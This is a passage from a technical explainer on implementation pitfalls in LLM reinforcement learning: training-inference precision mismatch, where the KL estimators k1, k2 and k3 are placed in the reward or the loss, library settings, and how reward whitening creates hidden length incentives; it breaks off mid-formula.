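*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tests the effect of this mismatch by comparing vLLM with VeXact, a new sampler whose token probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. In REINFORCE training of a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token), the vLLM run began to degrade after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while the VeXact run reached 0.753.

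The same paper tests GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, taking the old probabilities in the denominator of the policy ratio either from the training engine, which recomputes them, or from the sampler. Both choices failed with vLLM. The reward eventually fell to nearly zero with recomputed probabilities and to about 0.4 with the sampler's, while the VeXact run stayed near 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, the estimated KL between the old and current policies stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps even though the reward was already falling, so a normal KL curve is weak evidence that the two engines agree.

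Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) explains how a precision mismatch can cause this failure. The test rewards a small model for short answers, which should be easy to learn. Training used 32-bit numbers (FP32) while vLLM used BF16, a 16-bit format with coarse rounding, and the run failed to converge. By step 50, rounding alone changed the policy ratio by more than 10% for 26% of tokens. PPO's clipping formula, which GRPO shares, handles this rounding error like a real change in the policy and removes the gradient for tokens that cross the limit, an effect Hugging Face calls "phantom clipping". Removing the rounding gap from the ratio restored convergence, even though the gradients still used FP32.

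### Three kinds of correction

The code can correct the KL estimate with importance weights, multiplying each token's contribution by π/q to give more weight to tokens that the sampler picks too rarely. In the worked example, the weights are 1.33 and 0.5, and the weighted average log-ratio is 0.193, which is the true KL. Importance weights can't correct the estimate under top-k sampling, because excluded tokens never appear in the samples and so can't be reweighted.

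A few tokens can have very large weights, so Yao and colleagues cap the weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the gradient's error. For a trained mixture-of-experts model, the calculated bound is over twenty times as large with uncapped weights as with no correction. The paper's method lowers the cap for tokens the model is confident about. It had the best average score across five mathematics benchmarks on each of three models.

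Weighting each token separately leaves another error, because the text before that token also came from q. Weighting the whole answer by the product of its token ratios corrects this but adds noise. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared these options on 1,460 problems that the starting model sometimes solved. The results below come from the paper's runs in verl, all in BF16 except the last.

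| Method | Peak training accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no correction | 73% | yes |
| Capped token weights | 82% | yes |
| Answer weights, dropping answers above a limit | 95% | no |
| FP16 for sampling and training | 99% | no |

Token weights did better in the VeXact experiments, where a run that capped them and rejected answers with a large total mismatch closely tracked the exact run. But the researchers had the exact run for comparison, and an ordinary project has no such run for tuning its thresholds. verl's *Rollout Correction* offers capping and rejection methods like these as a library feature.

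FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 uses more of them for precision and fewer for range. The next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.008 in BF16. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch between sampling and training probabilities over whole answers was about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) uses an 8-bit format for both sampling and training, and reports that this removes the mismatch caused by sampling in 8 bits and training in BF16. That mismatch was worse in larger mixture-of-experts models.

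Using the same number format for training and sampling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a stable run. Qi and colleagues got a stable run from BF16 training with FP32 sampling, although sampling took nearly three times as long. In Hugging Face's test, a run with BF16 weights and BF16 sampling failed at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Rounding may be a separate cause of that failure. By the post's arithmetic, BF16 numbers near 1 are 0.0078 apart, so an update of 10⁻⁶ is lost.

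*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch also depends on the weights training has reached, and that smaller updates suppress it. In Hugging Face's test, however, raising the learning rate tenfold fixed the failing runs. That test lasted only about 100 steps, so it can't show whether the larger updates would have caused problems later.

The sampling and training engines can compute exactly the same probabilities if their kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, match and use a fixed order of operations. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes checking every kernel call in the forward pass to achieve this. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) extends the approach to a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which makes each step take 25% longer. Mixture-of-experts models have an extra source of mismatch because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to different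 parts of the network. *DeepSeek-V3.2* records which parts the sampler used and reuses those choices in training.

Jiang saw no meaningful gain in reward over 50 steps. The run may have been too short, since the large vLLM run in the VeXact experiments improved for 280 steps before it degraded. Jiang also cites a run by the company Fireworks in which clipping discarded about 45% of tokens and the reward collapsed much sooner, around step 20, while a run with exactly matching engines stayed stable.

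### How much this matters for the KL penalty

Hugging Face's measurements allow a rough estimate for PPO-based RLHF. In its failing run, the training engine's log-probabilities averaged 0.0105 lower per token than those from a BF16 pass that stood in for the sampler. If π is the training engine's distribution and q is the sampler's, the average of log(π/q) over samples from q is −KL(q‖π). Any mismatch between the two therefore makes the average negative, although the post treats the negative value as a systematic bias.

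Over a 53-token summary, this gap would lower the measured KL by about 0.56. At β = 0.05, the policy would gain about 0.03 points of reward, which is small compared with differences between reward-model scores. A minimum length or top-k setting could easily have a larger effect. Over a 10,000-token answer, the same gap would lower the measured KL by 105 and add about 5 points, which could outweigh the reward-model score if the run used a KL penalty. These figures come from a run with mismatched precisions and would differ in other systems. Phantom clipping is a more direct concern for PPO with short answers because it acts on each token separately and doesn't have to accumulate over a long answer.

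## Putting the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss

A program can measure the KL divergence correctly and still apply the wrong penalty, because training follows the gradient of the KL, not its value. PPO-based RLHF traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward. GRPO popularized adding the KL estimate to the loss instead and computing the gradient by automatic differentiation. Adding it to the loss can change the optimum or remove the penalty altogether, even when the logged KL looks normal.

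### Three estimates of the KL

John Schulman, the first author of the original PPO paper, described three formulas for estimating the KL in a blog post. Write L for the log-ratio log(π/ρ) of a sampled token or answer. Then

k1 = L

k2 = L²/2

k3 = L + ρ/π − 1.

The last section's example had two tokens, with ρ = (0.5, 0.5), π = (0.8, 0.2) and a true KL of 0.193:

| | Token A | Token B | Average | Standard deviation |
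|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, which means that their average over samples from π equals the KL. The extra term in k3, ρ/π − 1, averages to zero because the probabilities in ρ sum to one. It also makes k3 non-negative and, in this example, much less noisy than k1. k2 is slightly biased but works well when π and ρ are close.

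k3 loses its advantage when π gives some text far less probability than ρ does. With π = (0.999, 0.001), the standard deviation of k1 is 0.22 and that of k3 is 15.6, because token B is rare but has a k3 of 493. Amini and colleagues saw this with a GPT-2 model tuned to write positive film reviews. For single samples, k1 averaged 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3 averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute k3's apparent bias to numerical instability. They applied k3 to the probability ratio of a whole text, whereas RLHF libraries usually apply it to each token, where the ratios are less extreme.

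### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

The KL is an average of k over samples from π:

KL = Σ π(y) k(y).

A change in the policy's weights affects this sum in two ways. It changes how often the policy samples each y, and it changes the value of k(y). The product rule gives one term for each:

∇KL = average of k × ∇log π + average of ∇k.

Putting the estimate in the reward keeps only the first term, because PPO doesn't differentiate the reward. Putting it in the loss keeps only the second, because automatic differentiation can't differentiate through the sampling step. If k is unbiased, the two terms add up to the right gradient, but either term alone may not equal it.

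The table gives both terms for the two-token example. The only weight is the logit of token A, so ∇log π is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The true gradient is 0.222. Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive value lowers A's probability from 0.8 towards the reference value of 0.5.

| | Kept by the reward | Kept by the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
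| k3 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives the results for the loss column. The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Code that differentiates k1 as a loss therefore adds noise to the gradient without penalizing KL.

The gradient of k2 is L × ∇log π, the same gradient that k1 gives when it is in the reward. So although k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, its gradient is correct, at least for a single choice.

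The gradient of k3 is (1 − ρ/π) × ∇log π. Averaged over π, this equals the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), the divergence in the other direction. Tang and Munos call KL(ρ‖π) the reverse KL, while Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, call it the forward KL.

Tang and Munos argue that the penalty produced by putting k3 in the loss is accidental. It comes entirely from the term ρ/π − 1, which is included only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant c leaves the KL estimate unbiased but multiplies the penalty by c, so a programmer who changed c to reduce noise further would unintentionally change the strength of the penalty too.

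The negative numbers in the reward column are worse than zeros because, with k3 in the reward, the penalty raises A's probability further above 0.5. k3 is largest for tokens the policy has already made rare, such as B. When the policy samples B, it receives a large negative reward, which makes B even rarer.

### A choice between two answers

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with scores of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and β = 0.5. Each version of the KL term leads to its own optimum:

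| KL term | Effective objective | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | score − β KL(π‖ρ) | 0.88 |
| k3 in the loss | score − β KL(ρ‖π) | 0.81 |
| k1 in the loss | score | 1 |
| k3 in the reward | score − β KL(π‖ρ) + β KL(ρ‖π) | 1, if training starts at ρ |

The first row is the stated objective. Its optimum gives the better answer odds of e² to 1, or 88%. For k3 in the loss, Tang and Munos give the optimum as

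π(y) = β ρ(y) / (μ − r(y)),

where the constant μ makes the probabilities sum to one. Here 0.25/(μ − 1) + 0.25/μ = 1, so μ = 1.309 and the better answer gets 0.25/0.309, or 81%.

The objective in the last row has no maximum because it adds KL(ρ‖π) as a bonus, and KL(ρ‖π) grows without limit as π's probability of either answer approaches zero. When the policy starts from ρ, the score pushes it towards the better answer, and the KL term then speeds up that shift.

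Tang and Munos checked the difference between the first two rows in a simulation with 100 possible answers and randomly drawn scores. With k3 in the loss, the policy converged to the optimum of the KL(ρ‖π) objective. Using more samples per update brought correct implementations closer to the stated optimum, but the error with k3 in the loss leveled off.

The gap between 88% and 81% looks small, but it depends heavily on β and ρ. The table applies the same two formulas to other cases, still with scores of 1 and 0:

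| ρ of the better answer | β | Stated objective | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 99.995% | 95% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 2% | 90% |

In the second case, putting k3 in the loss leaves the worse answer with a probability of about 5%, roughly a thousand times what optimizing the stated objective would give. KL(ρ‖π) is large when the policy stops producing text that the reference model would write, so the policy keeps producing some of that text even if it scores badly.

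The third case matters more for RLHF. The reference model gives the better answer only once in a million tries. If the policy gives it 90% of the time, KL(π‖ρ) is 12.1, so the stated penalty is 1.21, more than the 0.9 gain in average score. KL(ρ‖π) is only 2.3, which makes the penalty 0.23. At the same β, k3 in the loss therefore offers much weaker protection if the reward model overrates such an unlikely answer.

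The gradients have the same weakness. When the policy gives a token a million times its probability under the reference model, the log-ratio is 13.8, and k2 in the loss lowers the token's probability with that weight. The weight under k3 is 1 − ρ/π, which never exceeds 1. When the policy gives a token a hundredth of its reference probability, the weight is −4.6 under k2 and −99 under k3. The policy rarely samples such tokens, but each one can cause a large update under k3.

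### How a token affects later ones

An answer is a series of choices, and each token changes the text on which all later ones depend. The gradient of the KL for a whole answer is therefore the average of

Σₜ ∇log π(token t) × (Lₜ + Lₜ₊₁ + … + L of the last token).

With k1 in the reward and γ = 1, PPO includes this sum because a token's advantage counts all rewards from that token onward. A KL term computed separately for each token and added to the loss includes only that token's own contribution. The table shows the weight on each token's gradient in the weather example, before subtracting any baseline. A positive weight makes the token less likely.

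| | Sunny | and | warm | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio L | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| k1 in the reward | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.33 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The policy gives "and" less probability than the reference model does, so both k2 and k3 in the loss make "and" more likely. With k1 in the reward, the KL term makes it less likely, because the later tokens, "warm" and EOS, have high log-ratios.

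Suppose two opening words are equally likely under the reference model and lead to equally good answers, but the text following the first has 2 nats more KL. If the policy's later behavior is fixed, the stated objective makes the first word e² (about 7) times less likely than the second. A token-by-token loss doesn't have this effect, so its expected update at π* isn't zero and it fails the test from the first section. Tang and Munos add that k3 applied this way doesn't give even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers.

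k2 can be correct for whole answers if the code adds up the log-ratios first and then squares the total. Squaring each token's log-ratio separately loses the effect on later tokens. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, describes k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss as having equivalent gradients. That is true of a single choice or of k2 computed on the whole answer, but not of k2 applied to each token.

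The missing terms matter most when the policy is far from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL between them, with no other reward. A loss with the correct gradient for each token reduced the KL, while putting k3 in the loss did little to reduce it. Gradient estimates that included each token's effect on later tokens reduced the KL faster, and variance reduction improved them further.

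### Samples from an older policy

After PPO's first update step on a batch, the answers come from a slightly older policy, π_old. Standard PPO code leaves the KL penalty computed from π_old in the reward. Amini and colleagues show that the quantity this code penalizes is

KL(π‖ρ) − KL(π‖π_old).

The second term and its gradient are zero at the first step, so that step is correct. Later steps omit the penalty for moving away from π_old, but PPO's clipping already limits that movement.

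A KL term in the loss has no such correction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that GRPO averages k3 over samples from π_old without reweighting them. They fix this by multiplying each token's k3 by the ratio w = π/π_old.

This fix also matters at the first step, when w is exactly 1. Although w has no effect on the value there, it has a gradient, and the product rule gives

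∇(w × k3) = k3 × ∇log π + ∇k3.

These two terms make up the full gradient, and in the two-token example they add up to the correct value, −0.078 + 0.300 = 0.222. The code must let the gradient flow through w. If it treats w as a constant, the first term disappears and the update is again the one produced by putting k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues note that weighting each token this way corrects the gradient of the token's own KL but does not account for the token's effect on later tokens.

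*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses this correction in its GRPO-style training and reports that it helps training converge stably. According to the paper, plain k3 does worst on tokens that are much less likely under the current policy than under the reference model. These tokens have weights such as −99, and an older policy may still sample them often.

Putting k1 in the loss goes from useless to harmful when the samples come from an older policy, π_old. Minimizing k1 lowers the log-probability of every sampled token with the same weight. The average update is zero when the samples come from the current policy, but with samples from π_old it pushes the policy away from π_old, and the KL term doesn't limit how far.

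Another mistake, which Amini and colleagues warn against, is replacing k1 in PPO's reward with their exact KL at each position. The exact KL depends only on the preceding text, so it is the same whichever token the policy samples next. Subtracting it from that token's reward therefore acts like a baseline and doesn't affect the choice of that token. The penalty affects only earlier tokens, through the return.

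With the complete gradient, the new method produced 76% of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL. The comparison covered 18 sentiment models trained with the new method and 18 trained with the ordinary estimate, at values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. These runs replaced PPO's value model with a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt.

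### Experiments with four configurations

Shah and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set. A program checked the final answers, and the baseline was again leave-one-out. They made one update per batch, so the samples always came from the current policy. They tested k1 and k3 both in the reward and in the loss, at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

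| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | stable | unstable in many runs |
| k3 | partial or complete collapse at every β | stable |

Training with k1 in the loss should have matched training without a KL term, and it did in the stable Qwen runs. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1, and Shah and colleagues suggest that the zero-average noise k1 adds to the gradient was the cause. Their paper describes Qwen at β = 0.1 as stable in the text but unstable in a figure caption.

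The collapse with k3 in the reward fits the gradient calculation above, in which the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to the high bias and variance of this configuration. In a small model of binary sequences, where they could calculate the true gradient, k3 in the reward had the largest bias of the four configurations.

Of the two stable configurations, k1 in the reward performed better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 6.21% higher with k1 on mathematics tests and 19.06% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama scored 15.94% higher on mathematics and 3.65% higher on the science questions. These are relative improvements, so a rise from 50% to 55% would count as 10%.

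Another experiment supports the explanation that the gradient is what matters. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss keeps both terms of the gradient, so the gradient is correct for both k1 and k3. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen this way with each estimate for 150 steps at β = 0.1, and both versions beat k3 in the loss alone on every test. Using k3 in both places gave the best results on the science questions, even though training had collapsed with k3 in the reward alone.

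They also tested older samples by letting generation lag behind training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on a number puzzle at lags of 5, 10 and 20, with β = 0.005. Runs without a KL term became unstable, as did those with k1 in the loss or k3 in the reward. Training stayed stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at a lag of 10, k1 in the reward again gave better final scores than k3 in the loss.

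### How strong the case against k3 in the loss is

Putting k3 in the loss provably optimizes something other than the stated objective, but it is less certain whether this makes models worse. Training with k3 in the loss was stable in all of Shah and colleagues' main experiments, and many GRPO projects have used it successfully.

In one test, Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH and plotted reward against KL. At β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar curves. Tang and Munos suggest that the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of the KL to be nearly equal. k1 in the loss needed more KL than either to reach the same reward.

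The two studies may disagree partly because Shah and colleagues compare models trained with the same β, while Tang and Munos compare reward at the same KL. The same β can restrain the policy more in one placement than in the other. A weaker penalty generally gave better scores in Shah and colleagues' runs, and no penalty was best in a separate test on predicting what code does. Some of the advantage of putting k1 in the reward could therefore come from weaker restraint rather than a correct gradient.

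Shah and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in scores and didn't find one. KL(ρ‖π) stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from that setup's effective objective. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, stayed lower with k1 in the reward, but neither difference explains the gap.

None of these placement experiments used PPO with a value model and a reward model trained on preferences. Their rewards came from programs that check answers, which can't give gibberish a high score, so the experiments don't test the third case in the table of optima, where an unlikely answer gets a high score. The gap between the two directions of the KL could be larger in RLHF, since some of Huang and colleagues' runs reached a KL of 50 or more.

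Zhang and colleagues report higher accuracy for their corrected method, but the comparison doesn't isolate the correction's effect. With Qwen3-4B, their best version reached 52% on AIME 2025, against 47% for DAPO and 41% for GRPO. That version also used a different clipping rule and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy, which weakens the penalty over time. Neither direction of the KL was consistently better. In one version of the method, KL(π_old‖π) gave a best score of 62% on AIME 2024, against 53% for KL(π‖π_old), but on AIME 2025 the two were within a point.

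Zhang and colleagues show that k3 corresponds to an extended KL for distributions that needn't sum to one, and treat this as one of several designs to choose from, whereas Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a bug. It is a bug when a run's stated penalty is KL(π‖ρ), because the effective objective differs from the stated one.

### When k1 in the reward fails

Moving the penalty to the reward can cause a different problem in GRPO. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtracted the KL from the reward before GRPO's usual normalization. Training collapsed on all three Qwen3 models they tried, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters.

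If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only by β times the KL, so GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels β:

advantage = −(KL − mean KL) / standard deviation of KL.

When a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, the KL term has full strength however small β is. In groups with both correct and wrong answers, the differences in score dominate and β keeps most of its intended effect. The strength of the penalty therefore changes from prompt to prompt.

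Yao, Wang and colleagues argue more generally that subtracting the KL before GRPO's normalization gives a different objective from subtracting it afterwards. This is because, for rewards of 0 or 1, the normalized update raises 2 arcsin √p, a nonlinear function of the chance p of a correct answer, instead of p itself.

This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' results, because their leave-one-out baseline subtracts a mean without dividing by a standard deviation, and the GRPO variant they tested with older samples also omits the division. PPO with a value model doesn't normalize within groups either, so the cancellation doesn't occur there in the same form.

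The proposed solution is to normalize only the scores and then, for each token, subtract from the normalized score β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token through the end of the answer. This sum accounts for each token's effect on later ones. Because the KL term is part of the advantage, PPO's probability ratio multiplies it too.

The results on AIME 2024 were mixed, measured by the chance that at least one of 16 answers is correct. The 30-billion-parameter model reached 64% with the new method, 51% with the KL in the loss and 53% without a KL term. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the KL in the loss was better, at 47% against 41%. The new method uses k1 because k3 is never negative, so its sum over later tokens would always count against the current token.

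### Other variants

Some code limits the log-ratio to a fixed range before computing k3, to prevent overflow. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) points out that this removes the gradient outside the range. With a limit of 5, a token gets no penalty gradient once its probability exceeds e⁵ (about 148) times its reference value. The paper reports that a few such tokens typically drifted further before a run collapsed, and it replaces the flat part of the penalty curve with a sloped straight line.

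That paper also defines k3 as exp(L) − L − 1, while the usual version is exp(−L) + L − 1. With samples from π, the printed version is a biased estimate of the KL, averaging 0.167 instead of 0.193 in the two-token example. It also pulls hardest on tokens that the policy overuses, whereas the usual k3 pulls hardest on tokens that the policy has almost dropped.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also reports problems with k3, in this case for diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The paper computes one KL estimate for the whole answer, so the exponential in k3 can become enormous. After comparing k1, k2 and k3 on Sudoku puzzles, it adopts k2 because k2 is stable and has the correct gradient.

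Choosing a better estimator doesn't always help. *ARMOR* (2026) studied long training runs that eventually collapsed. With both k2 and k3, penalties with β up to 0.1 didn't prevent the collapse, while β = 1 prevented it but stopped the model from improving. *ARMOR* attributes this trade-off to the KL penalty itself.

### Settings in the libraries

PPO code that follows Ziegler and colleagues uses k1 in the reward, so the error is more likely when someone adapts GRPO code or turns on a KL loss in a library that supports KL in both the reward and the loss. Tang and Munos name TRL and Open Instruct, another open training library, among the projects with the kind of implementation they criticize.

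Shah and colleagues list the settings that give k1 in the reward:

| Library | Settings |
|---|---|
| verl | `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"` |
| OpenRLHF | leave out `use_kl_loss`; set `kl_estimator="k1"` |
| SkyRL | `trainer.algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True`, `trainer.algorithm.kl_estimator_type="k1"` |

They add that Prime-RL, the library they used for the tests with older samples, seems to have removed its KL loss. These are settings users can choose, not necessarily defaults, and libraries can change their defaults between versions. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends recording the estimator and its placement for every run. It says nearly every GRPO implementation gets the KL gradient wrong, and advises putting the KL in the reward until libraries include the reweighted version of k3. For GRPO, the qualification about normalization applies to this advice.

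*One to More, More to One* (2026), a training method for software engineering agents, uses both estimators. It puts k1 in the reward, with no gradient through the estimate. It logs k3, which is less noisy when the policies are close, only as a diagnostic, so k3's gradient is not used.

Each library in the table has separate settings for the estimator and its placement, and correcting a GRPO-style configuration requires changing both. Moving the penalty from the loss to the reward while leaving the estimator at k3 produces the configuration that collapsed at every β in Shah and colleagues' main experiments.

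## Whitening and rescaling rewards and advantages

To keep updates at a steady size, most PPO code also rescales the score before subtracting the KL penalty, the reward array afterwards, or the advantages. The arithmetic is almost the same in each place, but only some of these operations change which policy is best.

| Operation | Effective objective |
|---|---|
| Multiply the score by g | score − (β/g) × KL |
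| Add a constant to the score of every answer | the stated objective |
| Clip the score | clipped score − β × KL |
| Multiply the whole reward array by g | the stated objective |
| Add a constant c to every token's reward | score − β × KL + c × length |
| Subtract the mean from the advantages | the stated objective, very nearly |
| Divide the advantages by their standard deviation | the stated objective |

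The second row assumes the reward model scores every answer. If cut-off answers get a fixed −1 instead, the constant changes how they compare with finished ones.

### Gain and bias

OpenAI's 2019 code stores a gain and a bias with the reward model and outputs gain × raw score + bias. According to the 2023 blog post by Huang and colleagues, the code samples answers from the reference model, measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their raw scores, and sets

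gain = 1/σ, bias = −μ/σ.

Suppose μ is 4.8 and σ is 1.9, about what the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models in the 2024 paper had on validation data. The gain is then 0.53 and the bias −2.5, so a raw score of 6.7 becomes 1.0. The bias doesn't change the optimal policy, but the gain makes a run with β = 0.05 behave like a run on the raw scores with β = 0.095.

A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the rewards were normalized. Ziegler and colleagues normalized the reward model's outputs to keep their scale consistent. They retrained the reward model up to 19 times during a run, each time from a new random output layer. Without normalization, each retraining could have changed the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

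The code resets the gain to 1 and the bias to 0 before it measures the scores. A port that skips the reset would measure scores that are already normalized. If their mean were 0 and their standard deviation 1, the port would set the gain to 1 and the bias to 0, which would undo the normalization.

The 2024 reproduction adjusts only the bias, so the spread of scores differs between reward models. On the validation data, the average standard deviation was 1.36 for the 2.8-billion-parameter models and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion-parameter models. With the same β of 0.05, the KL penalty was about 40% stronger relative to that spread for the smaller models.

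### Running statistics and clipping

Later code often updates the mean and standard deviation during training. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), an early study of which PPO techniques matter for language models, tested several versions on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its recommended recipe, PPO-max, normalizes each score using the running mean and standard deviation of past scores, clips the result to the range [−δ, δ], and then adds the KL penalty.

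With running statistics, the gain changes during training, and the effective β changes with it. Relative to the raw score, the penalty has weight β × σ. If the policy settles on answers with similar scores and σ falls from 1.9 to 0.6, the penalty loses about two thirds of its strength. If the statistics weight all past batches equally, rising scores can increase σ and strengthen the penalty. Neither change is visible in a log of β alone, so runs that use running statistics should also log β × σ.

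Clipping changes the optimum even when the normalization statistics are fixed. Suppose two answers have normalized scores of 1.5 and 0.9 and equal probability under the reference model, with β = 0.1. Without clipping, the optimal policy makes the first answer e⁶, or about 400, times as likely as the second. Clipping at δ = 0.8 reduces both scores to 0.8, so the optimal policy gives the answers equal probability. This can be deliberate, since very high scores may be the reward model's mistakes. But a running mean weakens the protection. As the policy improves, the mean rises and raises the raw score at which clipping starts, so the policy can keep increasing its raw score.

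The experiments in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* are consistent with this. Runs with different clipping ranges looked alike early on, but those with wider ranges later moved further from the starting policy and reached higher scores. Even a tight range of δ = 0.3 seemed stable only for a time, because the metrics that had accompanied collapse in other runs kept rising. The paper warns that higher scores didn't mean better answers according to human raters, and recommends combining loose clipping with other constraints, especially a KL penalty.

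In the same paper, dividing the reward by a running standard deviation, without subtracting a mean, made no visible difference. The runs seem to have had no KL penalty, since the paper adds one only in its next set of experiments. In that case the division has no β to change, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels a constant factor in the gradient. The result is therefore weak evidence about runs with a KL penalty in the reward.

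The paper also argues that rescaling scores and rescaling advantages should in theory have similar effects. They may have similar effects on the size of the updates, but not on the optimum. Clipping scores can give a better answer the same score as a worse one. Clipping advantages leaves π* a stationary point, because with an exact value model every advantage there is zero. Until the policy reaches π*, however, clipping advantages reduces the influence of rare, large positive ones.

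The *OpenRLHF* paper (2024) also lists reward normalization among its stabilizing techniques. An older version of Hugging Face's trainer had separate options for dividing scores by a standard deviation, subtracting their mean and clipping them, all off by default. That version also adjusted β by default to move the KL towards a target, which would eventually have compensated for any change of scale, but not for clipping.

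### The constant in reward whitening

OpenAI's 2019 code also whitens the reward array, after adding the score and subtracting the KL penalty. Let x be one token's reward, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of all token rewards in the minibatch, the part of a batch used for one update. The code replaces x with

(x − m)/s + m.

Adding m back looks as if it restores what the subtraction removed. But the code subtracts m before dividing and adds it back afterwards, so the two don't cancel:

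(x − m)/s + m = x/s + m(1 − 1/s).

The first term only rescales the whole reward, including the KL penalty, so it doesn't change the optimum. The second term is a constant c added to every token's reward.

If all answers have the same number of tokens, c adds the same total to each and is harmless. OpenAI's 2019 system kept sampling past EOS to a fixed length, so every answer in the style tasks received 24c. In a system whose answers can stop early, the same function rewards or penalizes length.

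Take an answer of 53 tokens with a score of 2 on the last token and zeros elsewhere, ignoring the KL penalty. The mean is 2/53 = 0.038, and the standard deviation is 0.272. Hence

c = 0.038 × (1 − 1/0.272) = −0.10.

Each zero becomes −0.10, and the 2 becomes 7.25. The rewards still add up to 2 because whitening with the mean added back preserves the batch total, so checking the average reward does not reveal the problem. If the score is −2, the mean changes sign and the standard deviation stays the same, so each zero becomes +0.10.

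To compare c with the score, multiply the whitened reward by s. The effective objective is then

score − β × KL + m(s − 1) × length.

| Batch | m | s | c | Effect of one more token, in score points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 tokens, score 2 | 0.038 | 0.272 | −0.101 | −0.027 |
| 53 tokens, score −2 | −0.038 | 0.272 | +0.101 | +0.027 |
| 23 tokens, score 2 | 0.087 | 0.408 | −0.126 | −0.051 |
| 53 tokens, score 8 | 0.151 | 1.088 | +0.012 | +0.013 |

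Usually s is below 1, because most token rewards are close to zero. Whitening then favors short answers when the average reward is positive and long ones when it is negative. The last row shows that very high scores can push s above 1 and reverse the preference. The third row shows that the penalty per token grows as answers get shorter, so the effect can reinforce itself.

A penalty of 0.027 points per token can have a large effect when β is small. At β = 0.05, with m and s held fixed, each additional token multiplies an answer's probability under the optimal policy by e^(−0.027/0.05), or about 0.58. If two answers have the same score and the same probability under the reference model, but one is ten tokens shorter, the shorter one would be about 240 times as likely. In practice m and s change with the policy, so these figures describe the incentive at one point in training rather than the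 final policy.

The simplest repair is to divide the rewards by s without adding or subtracting a constant. Code that whitens the advantages can leave the rewards unscaled. Hugging Face's current trainer still offers reward whitening, but the option is off by default. The function that computes PPO advantages in verl whitens only the advantages.

### Two ways to misread the function

The function's `shift_mean` argument is easy to set incorrectly. The function adds the mean back when `shift_mean` is False in the code that Huang and colleagues print, but they write in both the paper and the blog post that it does so when `shift_mean` is True. OpenAI's code passes False for rewards and True for advantages.

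Someone who wrote the whitening function from the prose description but kept OpenAI's calls to it would add the mean back to the advantages but not to the rewards. Each reward would become (x − m)/s. In the first example, this would raise the penalty for one more token from 0.027 to 0.038 score points. The length effect would also no longer disappear when s = 1.

A reader's comment under the blog post raises another possible mistake. The function multiplies by `rsqrt(var)`, and the reader asks whether it should divide instead. Multiplying is correct, because `rsqrt` is the reciprocal of the square root. Dividing would turn the whitened reward into

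x × s + m(1 − s),

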